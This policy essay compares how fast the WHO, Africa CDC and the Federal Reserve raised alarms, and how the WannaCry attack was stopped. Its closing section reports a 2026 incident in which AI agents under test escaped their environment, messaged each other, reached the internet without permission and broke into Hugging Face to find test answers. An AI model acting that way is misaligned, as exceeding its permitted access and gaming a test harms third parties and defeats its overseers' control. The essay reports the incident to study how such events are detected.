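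Africa CDC's emergency declarations may share some of the faults of the WHO's. Africa CDC's statute neither defines a continental emergency nor gives criteria for declaring one, and requires only "close consultation" with the affected countries. In 2024 a group of twenty advisers wrote their own definition, with criteria in nine areas that ranged from the severity of the disease to public fear, but the next group could write different ones. Affected countries also have the same reason to resist a declaration, because they may lose trade and visitors whichever organisation makes it.

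Africa CDC also lacks the money and staff to supply vaccines, tests and health workers on its own. Governments could get conflicting signals if only one of Africa CDC and the WHO declared an emergency. During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, an expert committee advised the WHO's members to consider what regional alerts would add, since the Director-General can already declare a PHEIC for an outbreak that is mostly in one region. The European Union gave itself a similar power in 2022.

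The objection about duplication depends on the WHO acting in time. A regional alarm would be most useful when the WHO is late. The mpox case can't show how well a regional alarm would work in that situation, because the two declarations came only a day apart.

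## From the first Wuhan reports to the word "pandemic"

The WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) 30 days later and called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days after that. People who say the alarm came too late may mean that information was slow to leave Wuhan, that the WHO was slow to decide, or that governments were slow to act on its decision.

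The most thorough account of these delays comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts that the Director-General set up in 2020 after the World Health Assembly asked for a review. For its main report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Panel interviewed officials in China and elsewhere and read the WHO's internal correspondence. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* notes that the Panel avoided assigning blame, so its criticism of particular governments may be gentler than its evidence would support.

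### What Wuhan knew and what the WHO heard

Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, dates the first known case to 8 December. On 24 December, doctors sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual drugs. Two days later, a woman who had visited the Huanan Seafood Market sought treatment. Her husband and son had not been to the market, but their chest scans showed the same pattern. The Independent Panel concludes that by the end of the month there were signs, though no proof, that the disease was spreading between people.

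On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to the city's hospitals and, according to Xu, reported the cases to the national authorities. A Chinese business publication printed one of the notices the next morning. The news reached the WHO that day by three routes, none of which was a direct notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the reports and emailed the WHO to ask about them. A translation appeared on ProMED, a website that collects reports of outbreaks, where the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The WHO's office in China found a bulletin about 27 cases on the Wuhan commission's website.

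The WHO asked China for more information on 1 and 2 January, according to its chronology (WHO, 2020). Chinese officials supplied details of 44 patients on 3 January. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus, as the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records. The WHO alerted every member government on 5 January.

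News of the outbreak reached the WHO quickly, a day after the notices to hospitals and five days after the health commission first heard of the infected family. Information about what the virus was and how it spread took much longer.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. Laboratories abroad needed a sequence to design a test, and the WHO published its first testing protocol two days after one became public, on 13 January. The nine-day wait probably delayed the development of tests abroad.

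China confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting each other, 20 days after the WHO had first heard of the outbreak. According to the Lowy Institute, national health officials had warned in a closed conference call on 14 January of a major public health event. The call suggests that they were more worried than they said in public, though it doesn't prove that they were certain about how the virus spread.

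The WHO's messages that day were confusing. At a press briefing it said limited spread between people was "certainly possible", but on Twitter it reported that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of such spread. Both statements were accurate, though a health minister who saw only the tweet could easily have been reassured.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response praises the doctors in Wuhan and is more critical of the official channels. Its *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion to the main report, finds that information about cases "was not available quickly enough" and that some of the treaty's reporting requirements are too vague. It also says the WHO should have told governments to assume from the start that the disease was contagious. New respiratory viruses usually are, and waiting for proof gave this one three weeks to spread.

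The WHO can fairly say that it had to rely on the information China gave it. Its staff did not reach Wuhan until 20 January, five days after the Chinese authorities agreed to the visit. But the WHO didn't need access to Wuhan to give the precautionary advice the Panel has in mind, because that advice would have rested on what scientists already knew about similar viruses.

### The divided committee

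The 15-member Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January, and its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. Wuhan announced that it was shutting down its transport, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day to consider the new information.

On 23 January, Chinese officials told the committee that they had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. In Wuhan the virus had already passed through four generations of patients, each infecting the next. Japan, Thailand and South Korea also reported on their cases. After three more hours the members were still evenly split, so the committee did not advise a declaration, and Tedros accepted that.

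Several members of the committee thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given its "restrictive and binary nature" (WHO, 2020). The Director-General either declares one or doesn't, and these members wanted an intermediate level of alert. The chair, Didier Houssin, also told reporters that there were few cases abroad and that China was taking strong measures. According to the WHO's later chronology, some members also felt they had too little information.

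These reasons are understandable, but they don't fit the treaty's definition very well, because it depends on the risk to other countries and the possible need for a coordinated response. In the same statement, the committee wrote that people were infecting each other, that a quarter of confirmed cases were severe and that cases might appear "in any country". It also urged the WHO to send an international mission. Members who accepted all of this and still voted no seem to have considered whether a declaration would be useful rather than whether the outbreak met the definition.

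The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, which would make the WHO's decision eight days late. The Panel mostly blames the regulations, which it calls "a conservative instrument" that holds back rapid action. This somewhat understates Tedros's responsibility, because the regulations allowed him to side with the half of the committee that wanted a declaration.

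However, he had a practical reason to wait. On 27 January he left for Beijing, where he met President Xi Jinping and secured agreement for an international team to visit China. A declaration that China opposed might have prevented that agreement. Nobody can know whether it would have, and the team's visit was slow to begin. Its advance party got final approval on 9 February, and the full mission began work on 16 February, 19 days after the meeting with Xi.

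The committee met again on 30 January. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost fourteen times as many as a week earlier, partly because of more testing. There were 83 cases in 18 other countries, according to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). The WHO later raised the figure to 98, presumably because some reports arrived late. Nobody outside China had died.

This time the committee advised a declaration, and Tedros made one that evening. It was the sixth PHEIC since governments agreed the regulations in 2005 (archived WHO timeline, 2020). The committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found and isolated cases, traced contacts and kept people apart. It advised against restricting travel or trade, and asked governments to see the declaration as a sign of support for China.

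### The lost month

Most governments did little for the next several weeks. The WHO counted 176 cases outside China on 4 February, and Tedros spoke of a "window of opportunity". The agency began daily press briefings the next day. On 24 February the leaders of the mission to China warned that much of the world was not ready, "in mindset and materially", to do what China had done. Confirmed cases worldwide passed 100,000 on 7 March.

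The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments delayed because they didn't fully understand the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less harmful than acting while the danger was uncertain. A minister who closed schools in early February would certainly have caused disruption right away. The harm from doing nothing would come later, if at all, and most other ministers were doing nothing too.

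Narrow testing criteria made waiting look more reasonable than it was. Many countries tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so they found cases mainly among travellers and missed the virus where it was already spreading at home. The resulting low counts made the outbreak seem under control.

The WHO's defence is strongest for this period. It raised its highest alarm when fewer than a hundred cases were known abroad, and governments then had 41 days before it used the word "pandemic". In his speech on 11 March, Tedros said the WHO had called every day for "urgent and aggressive action". He added that for many countries the question was no longer whether they could contain the virus but "whether they will".

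Still, the agency's message had been less clear than he suggested. While calling for strong measures, the WHO had told governments not to restrict travel, the one measure many of them could take quickly. Tedros had also said on 4 February that 99% of cases were in China. He meant this as a reason to act while the numbers elsewhere were small, but it could just as easily have persuaded a government that the outbreak was China's problem.

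Some governments had acted before the WHO did. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. The Panel studied 28 countries and found that the ones that acted early and broadly did much better. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to stop the virus completely, mostly under a single national command. Many Asian governments had built such systems after SARS in 2003.

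That comparison probably exaggerates the value of speed. The Panel chose its 28 countries partly by their death rates, to include the best, the worst and the middling, and choosing them this way makes it easy to find habits that the successful ones shared. The successful countries also had recent experience of epidemics, and New Zealand is a remote island nation. But official measures of preparedness predicted success less well than speed did. The United States came first in the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, and then had one of the largest outbreaks in the world.

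Even governments that wanted to act were short of supplies. Tedros warned in early February that masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. By March, manufacturers could meet only about 60% of demand, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods. The WHO had no stockpile big enough to fill the gap.

By March, many people were pressing the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. Everyone knew what a pandemic was, but few people seemed to realise that a PHEIC was already the highest level of alarm available. The Panel attributes the pressure partly to this misunderstanding. Many governments acted in the days after 11 March, but by then Italian hospitals were overflowing and cases were multiplying in other countries, so it's hard to say how much the word "pandemic" contributed.

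### What an earlier declaration would have changed

Some rough arithmetic shows why the length of each delay matters. If each infected person infects *R* others, and this takes *g* days, an uncontrolled outbreak grows over *t* days by a factor of:

growth = R^(t/g)

On 23 January the committee heard a preliminary estimate that *R* was between 1.4 and 2.5. If *g* is seven days, an uncontrolled outbreak would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 in the eight days between the Panel's date and the actual declaration, and by a factor of between 7 and more than 200 in the 41 days between the declaration and the word "pandemic". The second range is very wide, and the formula ignores everything people did to slow the virus, but delay clearly does more harm the longer it lasts.

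In the 2020 study *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Shengjie Lai, Nick Ruktanonchai and colleagues modelled the epidemic using data on people's movements between Chinese cities. They estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier.

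Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman asked a similar question in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They found that if Americans had reduced their contacts one week sooner in March, there would have been roughly half as many recorded deaths by 3 May.

Both studies make the doubtful assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier. On 2 January, three weeks before Wuhan's lockdown, officials there knew of a few dozen patients and no deaths. It is hard to imagine them confining 11 million people on that evidence, or people obeying as willingly. Americans stayed at home in March partly because they had seen what was happening in Italy and New York. The studies also count results only up to a fixed date, so some infections they count as prevented might only have been delayed.

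More importantly, both studies show what earlier action would have achieved, not earlier declarations, and a declaration helps only if it leads to action. The American measures in the second study began in mid-March, more than six weeks after the WHO declared the PHEIC. The United States could have started them a week earlier without anything further from the WHO. If most governments were waiting for sick people to appear in their own hospitals, declaring the PHEIC eight days earlier, on 22 January, would not have made them act sooner.

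An earlier declaration might have helped a little. Some governments that responded to the PHEIC would have responded a week sooner, and laboratories and manufacturers might have started earlier too. But clearer information from China in the first half of January would probably have helped more. It would have come before the Lunar New Year holiday, while people were still travelling freely in and out of Wuhan, and it might have changed what both Chinese and foreign authorities did.

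### The record of other declarations

The WHO's declaration for COVID-19 was one of its faster ones. Each period below starts with the first notice to the WHO, where there is a clear one. The 2018 Ebola period starts with the Congolese government's announcement of the outbreak, and the 2023 mpox period starts with the WHO's first bulletin on a new pattern of spread, so small differences between the rows mean little.

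| Event | Starting date | PHEIC | Days | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | Exaggerated the danger |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Far too late |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | Late, and ended too soon |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Too late, after three refusals |
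| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Too late |
| Mpox, worldwide | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Director-General overruled the committee |
| Mpox, Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | Too late |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 16 May 2026 | 11 | Outbreak found too late |

The table leaves out polio, which the WHO declared a PHEIC in May 2014. The WHO had already been fighting the disease for decades, so there is no sensible date to count from.

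The WHO declared a PHEIC faster for the 2009 influenza outbreak than for any other, and that declaration embarrassed it the most. In April 2009, American laboratories found a new H1N1 influenza virus in two children in California, while Mexico was investigating a wave of severe pneumonia. The WHO declared the PHEIC a week after the United States reported its cases. On 11 June it moved to the top level of a separate scale for influenza and announced a pandemic. The announcement triggered several governments' contracts to buy vaccine, and they ended up with millions of doses they didn't need because the illness was mild for most people.

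A 2010 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of frightening governments into wasting money. An investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* found that experts who had written WHO guidance on influenza drugs had been paid by the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO had added to the suspicion by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret. In 2011, an outside review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy.

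The complaint about exaggeration also looks weaker now than it did at the time. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Still, the WHO had learned that raising an alarm could damage its reputation even if it followed the rules.

The WHO was much slower to declare an emergency over the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The backlash over H1N1 may also have made the WHO more hesitant, but the documents contain more direct evidence of concerns about politics and trade.

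Concern about trade came up again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Emergency Committee declined to recommend a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By June Ebola had spread across the border to Uganda, but the acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, argued that a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead to restrictions that hurt Congo. By the time the committee changed its mind in July, more than 1,600 people had died.

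A committee can also act on very little evidence, as one did over Zika in 2016. Doctors in Brazil were seeing many babies with unusually small heads and suspected the Zika virus, which mosquitoes carry. David Heymann, who chaired the committee, explained in *The Lancet* that it recommended a PHEIC because of what nobody yet knew about these birth defects. He contrasted this with Ebola in 2014, when the danger was already well understood. In 2020, by contrast, half of the COVID-19 committee treated uncertainty as a reason to wait.

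This inconsistency is a general problem. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Lucia Mullen, Christina Potter and colleagues (2020) compared committees' published statements with the treaty's criteria. They found that committees applied the criteria unevenly and often explained their advice poorly. Some variation is reasonable, since the outbreaks were very different. But a government deciding whether to report or prepare for an outbreak can't easily predict what the WHO will do.

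Tedros relied less on his committees after COVID-19. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one. Most cases were among men who have sex with men, few patients died, and some members feared that an alarm would stigmatise those at risk. Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway. In August 2024, the committee supported him, and critics complained about the delay before the declaration. Congo had been reporting a worsening epidemic for months, and its first vaccines arrived only in September.

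His Ebola declaration of May 2026 was the first by any Director-General made without waiting for a committee, according to the WHO (2026). The committee agreed with him on 19 May. Only the H1N1 declaration had come sooner after the first notice.

Even so, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". According to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, Tedros answered that governments are responsible for finding outbreaks and that the WHO only supports them. Rubio was right that the outbreak was identified late. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, three weeks before laboratories identified the virus, and a WHO specialist thought the outbreak had probably begun about two months before the declaration.

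The reasons had little to do with the WHO's procedures. The early symptoms of Ebola look like those of malaria or typhoid. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested 20 samples with a standard kit designed for a more common type of Ebola, and all came back negative. The only laboratory in the country that could detect the Bundibugyo virus was 1,700 kilometres away in Kinshasa. Fighting had also driven health workers from their clinics.

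After the declaration, the outbreak took very different courses in the two countries it covered. Uganda postponed an annual religious celebration that can attract two million people, and traced and quarantined the contacts of its patients. By late August it had found no new cases since 16 July, and the Emergency Committee praised its "rapid control" of the virus, as the WHO reported. In Congo, where armed groups kept health workers out of some areas, the virus was still spreading in 48 health districts in mid-November. The WHO recorded 720 deaths there over the previous three weeks, 452 of them outside a treatment centre.

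## Why the Federal Reserve could move faster than the WHO

The Federal Reserve has not always been faster than the WHO. In 2007 it took 118 days to approve its first crisis swap line, almost four times as long as the WHO later took to declare an emergency over COVID-19. The table measures both institutions' response times from when each had clear notice of trouble.

| Crisis | Clock starts | Decision | Days |
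|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, mortgage crisis | 10 August 2007, Bernanke raises the idea | First swap line | 118 |
| Fed, Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008, Lehman fails | Lines for Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada | 3 |
| Fed, pandemic | End of February 2020, dollars become more expensive | Cheaper and longer loans | About 15 |
| WHO, H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009, the United States reports its cases | PHEIC | 7 |
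| WHO, COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, news arrives from Wuhan | PHEIC | 30 |
| WHO, COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | The word "pandemic" | 71 |

The Fed took fifteen days in 2020, but the five central banks with permanent swap lines could borrow dollars without waiting for a new decision.

The WHO's seven days in 2009 look less impressive when the count starts at the first sign of the outbreak. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) reports that Mexico's surveillance systems picked up an unusual number of influenza-like illnesses on 18 March, 38 days before the PHEIC. In Wuhan, doctors sent a puzzling sample to a laboratory 37 days before the COVID-19 declaration. The time from first suspicion to international alarm was therefore about the same in both outbreaks. In 2009 most of it passed before governments notified the WHO, and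 in 2020 most of it passed afterwards.

### How much was preparation?

The Fed cut its delay from 118 days to three in little more than a year. It had the same powers in 2008 as in 2007, but by 2008 it had a contract it could copy and auctions that worked. Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada had not been part of the 2007 arrangement, yet they joined within three days of Lehman's failure. The Fed evidently didn't need an agreement with every borrower before the crisis, as long as it had a tested model to follow.

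Preparation can't fully explain why the Federal Reserve moved faster in 2008, because the danger was also much greater. The committee may have been matching its effort to the threat when it spent four months on a mild squeeze and three days on a collapse. But in 2008 it did not have to start from scratch on the questions that had delayed the first swap line, such as whether Europeans needed the dollars and how the public would react. Preparation and the greater danger probably both mattered, but nobody can say in what proportion.

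Preparation is a weaker explanation for the WHO's record. H1N1 was the first emergency under the revised International Health Regulations, and the Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Katz credits years of planning. In 2003 the agency had to warn the world about SARS through a Saturday morning press conference, but by 2009 it could contact every government directly. The United States, Canada and Mexico had also written a joint pandemic influenza plan because they feared bird flu.

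The WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014 and 30 days over COVID-19 in 2020, although by then it had used the same regulations for more than a decade. A ready procedure allows a quick decision, but officials can still act slowly. Governments had also planned for influenza, which helped with H1N1, and affected countries promptly shared virus samples and genetic sequences.

### What the autumn of 2007 rules out

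Four conditions commonly used to explain the Fed's speed do not guarantee it, even together. These are the Fed's control of the dollar, market prices that reveal a financial panic at once, the small number of central banks the Fed deals with, and governors who know each other well. All four were in place on 10 August 2007, yet the first swap line took another four months.

Some of these advantages can also cause delay. The brief recovery in market prices that September helped persuade Bernanke to wait. Because the Fed had few partners, each one had more influence, and the ECB held out for an arrangement that made the crisis look American.

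The Fed's control of the dollar matters more once it has decided to act. It can create the dollars it lends, while the IMF has to work with money that its members have provided. According to Exante Data, the IMF's outstanding loans, excluding those to Argentina and the euro area, reached $100 billion only in December 2020, seven months after the Fed's swap lines had peaked at more than four times that amount.

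The WHO can sometimes supply resources too. In 2009, it and its regional office for the Americas arranged shipments of 489,000 courses of the influenza drug oseltamivir to Mexico and other countries in the region. But it could not create more courses the way the Federal Reserve creates dollars, by crediting an account.

The Fed's power to decide alone does not easily explain its speed, because the WHO concentrates authority more than the Fed does. The FOMC decides by vote, while the WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency by himself. Tedros did so over Ebola in May 2026, but not over COVID-19 when his committee split in January 2020. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British policy institute Chatham House, nevertheless attributes the speed of the 2008 response to emergency powers that bypassed the usual vetoes.

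Self-interest explains the difference better. In 2007 the benefit of lending abroad looked small to the FOMC and the political risk large, but by late 2008 it could see how such lending protected American markets. Self-interest usually discourages a government from reporting a new disease, though some report anyway. After Mexico and the United States reported H1N1, other countries advised against travel to North America, quarantined North Americans who might never have met an infected person, and blocked American pork, even though cooked pork could not transmit the virus.

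### The price of being wrong

The Fed loses very little if it opens a swap line that nobody needs. Canada, Brazil and New Zealand had lines in both crises and never drew on them. A temporary line expires, and a bank that borrowed out of caution pays the money back. A mistaken health alarm can make a country lose a season of tourism, and the WHO can't compensate it for the loss.

The WHO's reputation can suffer too, as it did after H1N1. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, an article on the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, argues that the 2014 epidemic met the legal criteria for a PHEIC in March, five months before the declaration. It links the delay to the WHO's retreat from active disease control, which criticism over H1N1 had sped up.

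Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, offers a different explanation, based on internal WHO documents and interviews. He argues that by 2014 specialists had come to see Ebola less as a potential global threat and more as a neglected tropical disease, so it ranked low among the dangers to watch. The two explanations are compatible, because an official who has recently suffered for raising a false alarm will want more evidence than usual, and will be slower to accept it if the disease is expected to stay in remote villages.

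Fear of error also fits the Fed's slow start. The first loans to the ECB carried almost no financial risk, but some officials feared a public backlash. The decision-makers seem to have given more weight to what they expected to suffer for a mistake than to the harm it would do to the world. This explanation covers more of the fast and slow cases than the others do, but it is suspiciously easy to apply, because a historian can find someone who was afraid before almost any late decision.

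### The best effort, the weakest effort and the sum

The difference in speed between the Fed and the WHO grows after each makes a decision. In March 2020, the European Central Bank was borrowing on the Fed's new terms within three days of the decision. Six weeks after the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, many governments had barely begun to act.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's efforts to protect a group can combine in different ways. Let *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* be the efforts of three countries, and *X* the protection that all of them get:

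best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The classic example of a weakest-link problem is a low island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission saves everybody. For greenhouse gases, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's cuts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from.

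Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2, and one of them then adds 3 units.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Best shot | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| A adds 3 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 21 |
| C adds 3 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 21 |

Extra effort by A, the most capable country, is wasted in a weakest-link problem, as is extra effort by C in a best-shot problem.

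The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), considers projects that one country can complete for everybody. If the country that benefits most would gain more than the project costs, it has reason to pay for the whole project. Suppose three countries would gain $12 billion, $5 billion and $3 billion. If the project costs $10 billion, the first country can pay for it alone and still come out ahead. If it costs $15 billion, the countries would gain $20 billion together, but no single one would pay for it, so they have to negotiate.

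Best-shot problems do not necessarily solve themselves, because when one effort is enough, every capable player can hope that somebody else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under all three rules. As theory predicts, free riding, which means leaving the effort to others, was most common under best shot. It was least common under weakest link, where the lowest effort decides the result and a player who shirks therefore gets less protection too.

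Other experiments are much less encouraging about weakest links. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe a game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and its payoffs follow this formula:

payoff = 60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only 10. Choosing 1 always earns 70.

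Everybody would do best at 7, so agreement ought to be easy. But a player has to trust all the others at once. Suppose there are seven other players, and each has a 90% chance of choosing at least 2. The chance that all seven do so is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A player who chooses 2 can then expect:

0.48 × 80 + 0.52 × 60 ≈ 69.6

That is slightly less than the safe 70, so even a player who trusts each of the others nine times out of ten should make the minimum effort. In repeated games the average choice fell below 2, and the lowest choice was soon close to 1.

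The two sets of experiments don't really conflict. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players moved one after another, so the later ones could see what the earlier ones had done. In the other game, players had to guess what the others would do. This suggests that governments would find a weakest-link problem easier to solve if they could check what other governments were doing.

### Dollars, outbreaks and vaccines

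Dollar lending comes closest to a best-shot public good, which a single provider can supply for everyone. It avoids the usual free riding because only the Fed can create new dollars, so it has no one else to wait for. William Poole's dissent in 2007 was in effect an attempt to have the ECB supply the dollars from its own reserves, which later proved too small.

Swap lines are an imperfect example of a best shot, because a true best shot protects everyone and the Fed can refuse a country a line, as it did Iceland and India. Countries it refuses still benefit from calmer markets, but they don't get the loans. The dollars also have to pass through a foreign central bank, and if that bank had no staff to run an auction, the Fed's effort would do little for the country's other banks.

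Not all of finance works this way. Barrett's example is the European Union's limit on government deficits, which depends on many countries restraining themselves. France and Germany exceeded it three years running, and in late 2003 the other governments chose not to punish them. The Fed's advantage therefore comes from the specific task of supplying dollars. A central bank would have no such advantage if it had to get twelve finance ministries to cut spending.

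Eradicating a disease is a pure weakest-link problem, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all of them. Governments solved this problem for smallpox, but the campaign took about ten years and about $100 million in foreign aid. Its success has been worth about $1.35 billion a year. The richer countries had good reason to pay for the poorer ones, but even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa, voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive.

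Caparrós and Finus argue that containing COVID-19 was a weakest-link problem too. Jee, a member of the WHO's Emergency Committee, seems to have thought similarly, writing in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of the declaration was to alarm countries with weak health systems into preparing promptly.

The formula is too strict for containment, though. If the lowest effort alone determined the outcome, New Zealand could not have kept the virus out while it spread elsewhere, and Uganda could not have stopped Ebola in 2026 while Congo struggled. A country can partly protect itself by closing its borders and tracing contacts. Its neighbours' failures make this harder and more expensive, but not useless. In experiments, players reached the best result when they could exclude the least cooperative member, and a travel ban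 is roughly an attempt to do the same. Caparrós and Finus doubt that countries can sustain this for long.

Often only one government has the facts needed to give the first warning of an outbreak, so its effort alone is enough, as with the Federal Reserve's supply of dollars. In Barrett's terms, however, that government may lose more by reporting than it gains, even though the world as a whole would gain far more.

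Vaccine discovery is a "best shot" problem, meaning that one successful effort can be enough for everyone. Researchers in the United States developed both polio vaccines with money from an American charity, and the rest of the world could use the results. Diseases that mainly affect poor countries get much less of this research, because no rich country gains enough to pay for it alone.

Vaccine production is closer to a sum, since every factory's doses add to the total. It can also be slow even when the science is easy. In 2009, manufacturers already made influenza vaccine every year, and six companies worked on one for H1N1, but they finished too late to change the course of the pandemic, according to *Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics*. They had to wait for a suitable strain of the virus and for import permits, and production then took five months.

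### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry began locking files on computers and demanding payment to release them. It spread between computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments and procedures.

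Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped the spread that afternoon while on holiday. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 and got a copy of the program from a colleague. He noticed that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it. He did this routinely to count infected machines and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, he writes in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). WannaCry turned out to contain an instruction to shut down if the address answered, so new infections stopped locking files roughly six hours after the attack began.

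Hutchins didn't know this at first. In the early evening an employee told him that registering the address had set off the encryption, and he panicked. Another researcher had posted the opposite on Twitter, and Hutchins confirmed it by letting the program attack his own test machine with and without the address.

Six hours is far quicker than anything the Fed or the WHO has managed, and nobody had declared an emergency or voted on anything. Part of this was luck. Hutchins suspects that the attackers added the check to avoid analysis by researchers but designed it badly, and he warned that they could remove it and start again. But somebody trying the address was not luck. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that trying such addresses was so common that another researcher would have done the same. In Barrett's terms, the job cost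 very little and gave the person who did it useful data, so nobody needed to wait for somebody else to do it.

The rest of the response depended on informal contacts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already ran a service for sharing information about attacks, where Hutchins first saw the scale of this one. The FBI and Shadowserver, a group that tracks malicious software, helped notify victims abroad. Microsoft issued a repair for versions of Windows it no longer supported. It had released one for newer versions in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Unlike registering the address, which took one person, repairing the flaw required the owner of every vulnerable machine to act.

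Wilkinson and colleagues think the informality may have made the response faster, but also point out that "no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms" to deal with the attack internationally. Some British hospital organisations shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. No one was responsible for telling every police force that Hutchins was on their side. According to Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*, which relays a TechCrunch report, law enforcement officers went to a data centre in France and seized two of the servers that he and a colleague were using, because they mistakenly believed the address was helping WannaCry to spread. If the address had gone offline, the program would have started locking computers again.

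## How governments would warn each other about an AI emergency

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given the models a difficult hacking test, and they went looking for the answers online. Nobody had told them to attack another company. They copied some private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it publishes. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

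The damage was small, but the case shows how slowly news of a real AI emergency might reach a government, and how much of the delay might come before anyone had a duty to report it.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

A developer is usually best placed to notice that its model is misbehaving, because it runs the model and keeps the records. OpenAI still took weeks to understand its records. The "agents" in the table are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

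| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, make repairs and let testing resume |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests |
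| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack. The managers who dealt with the July outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of the communication in May. The WHO's system has a similar gap between the local clinic and the national health ministry, where no deadline in hours applies.

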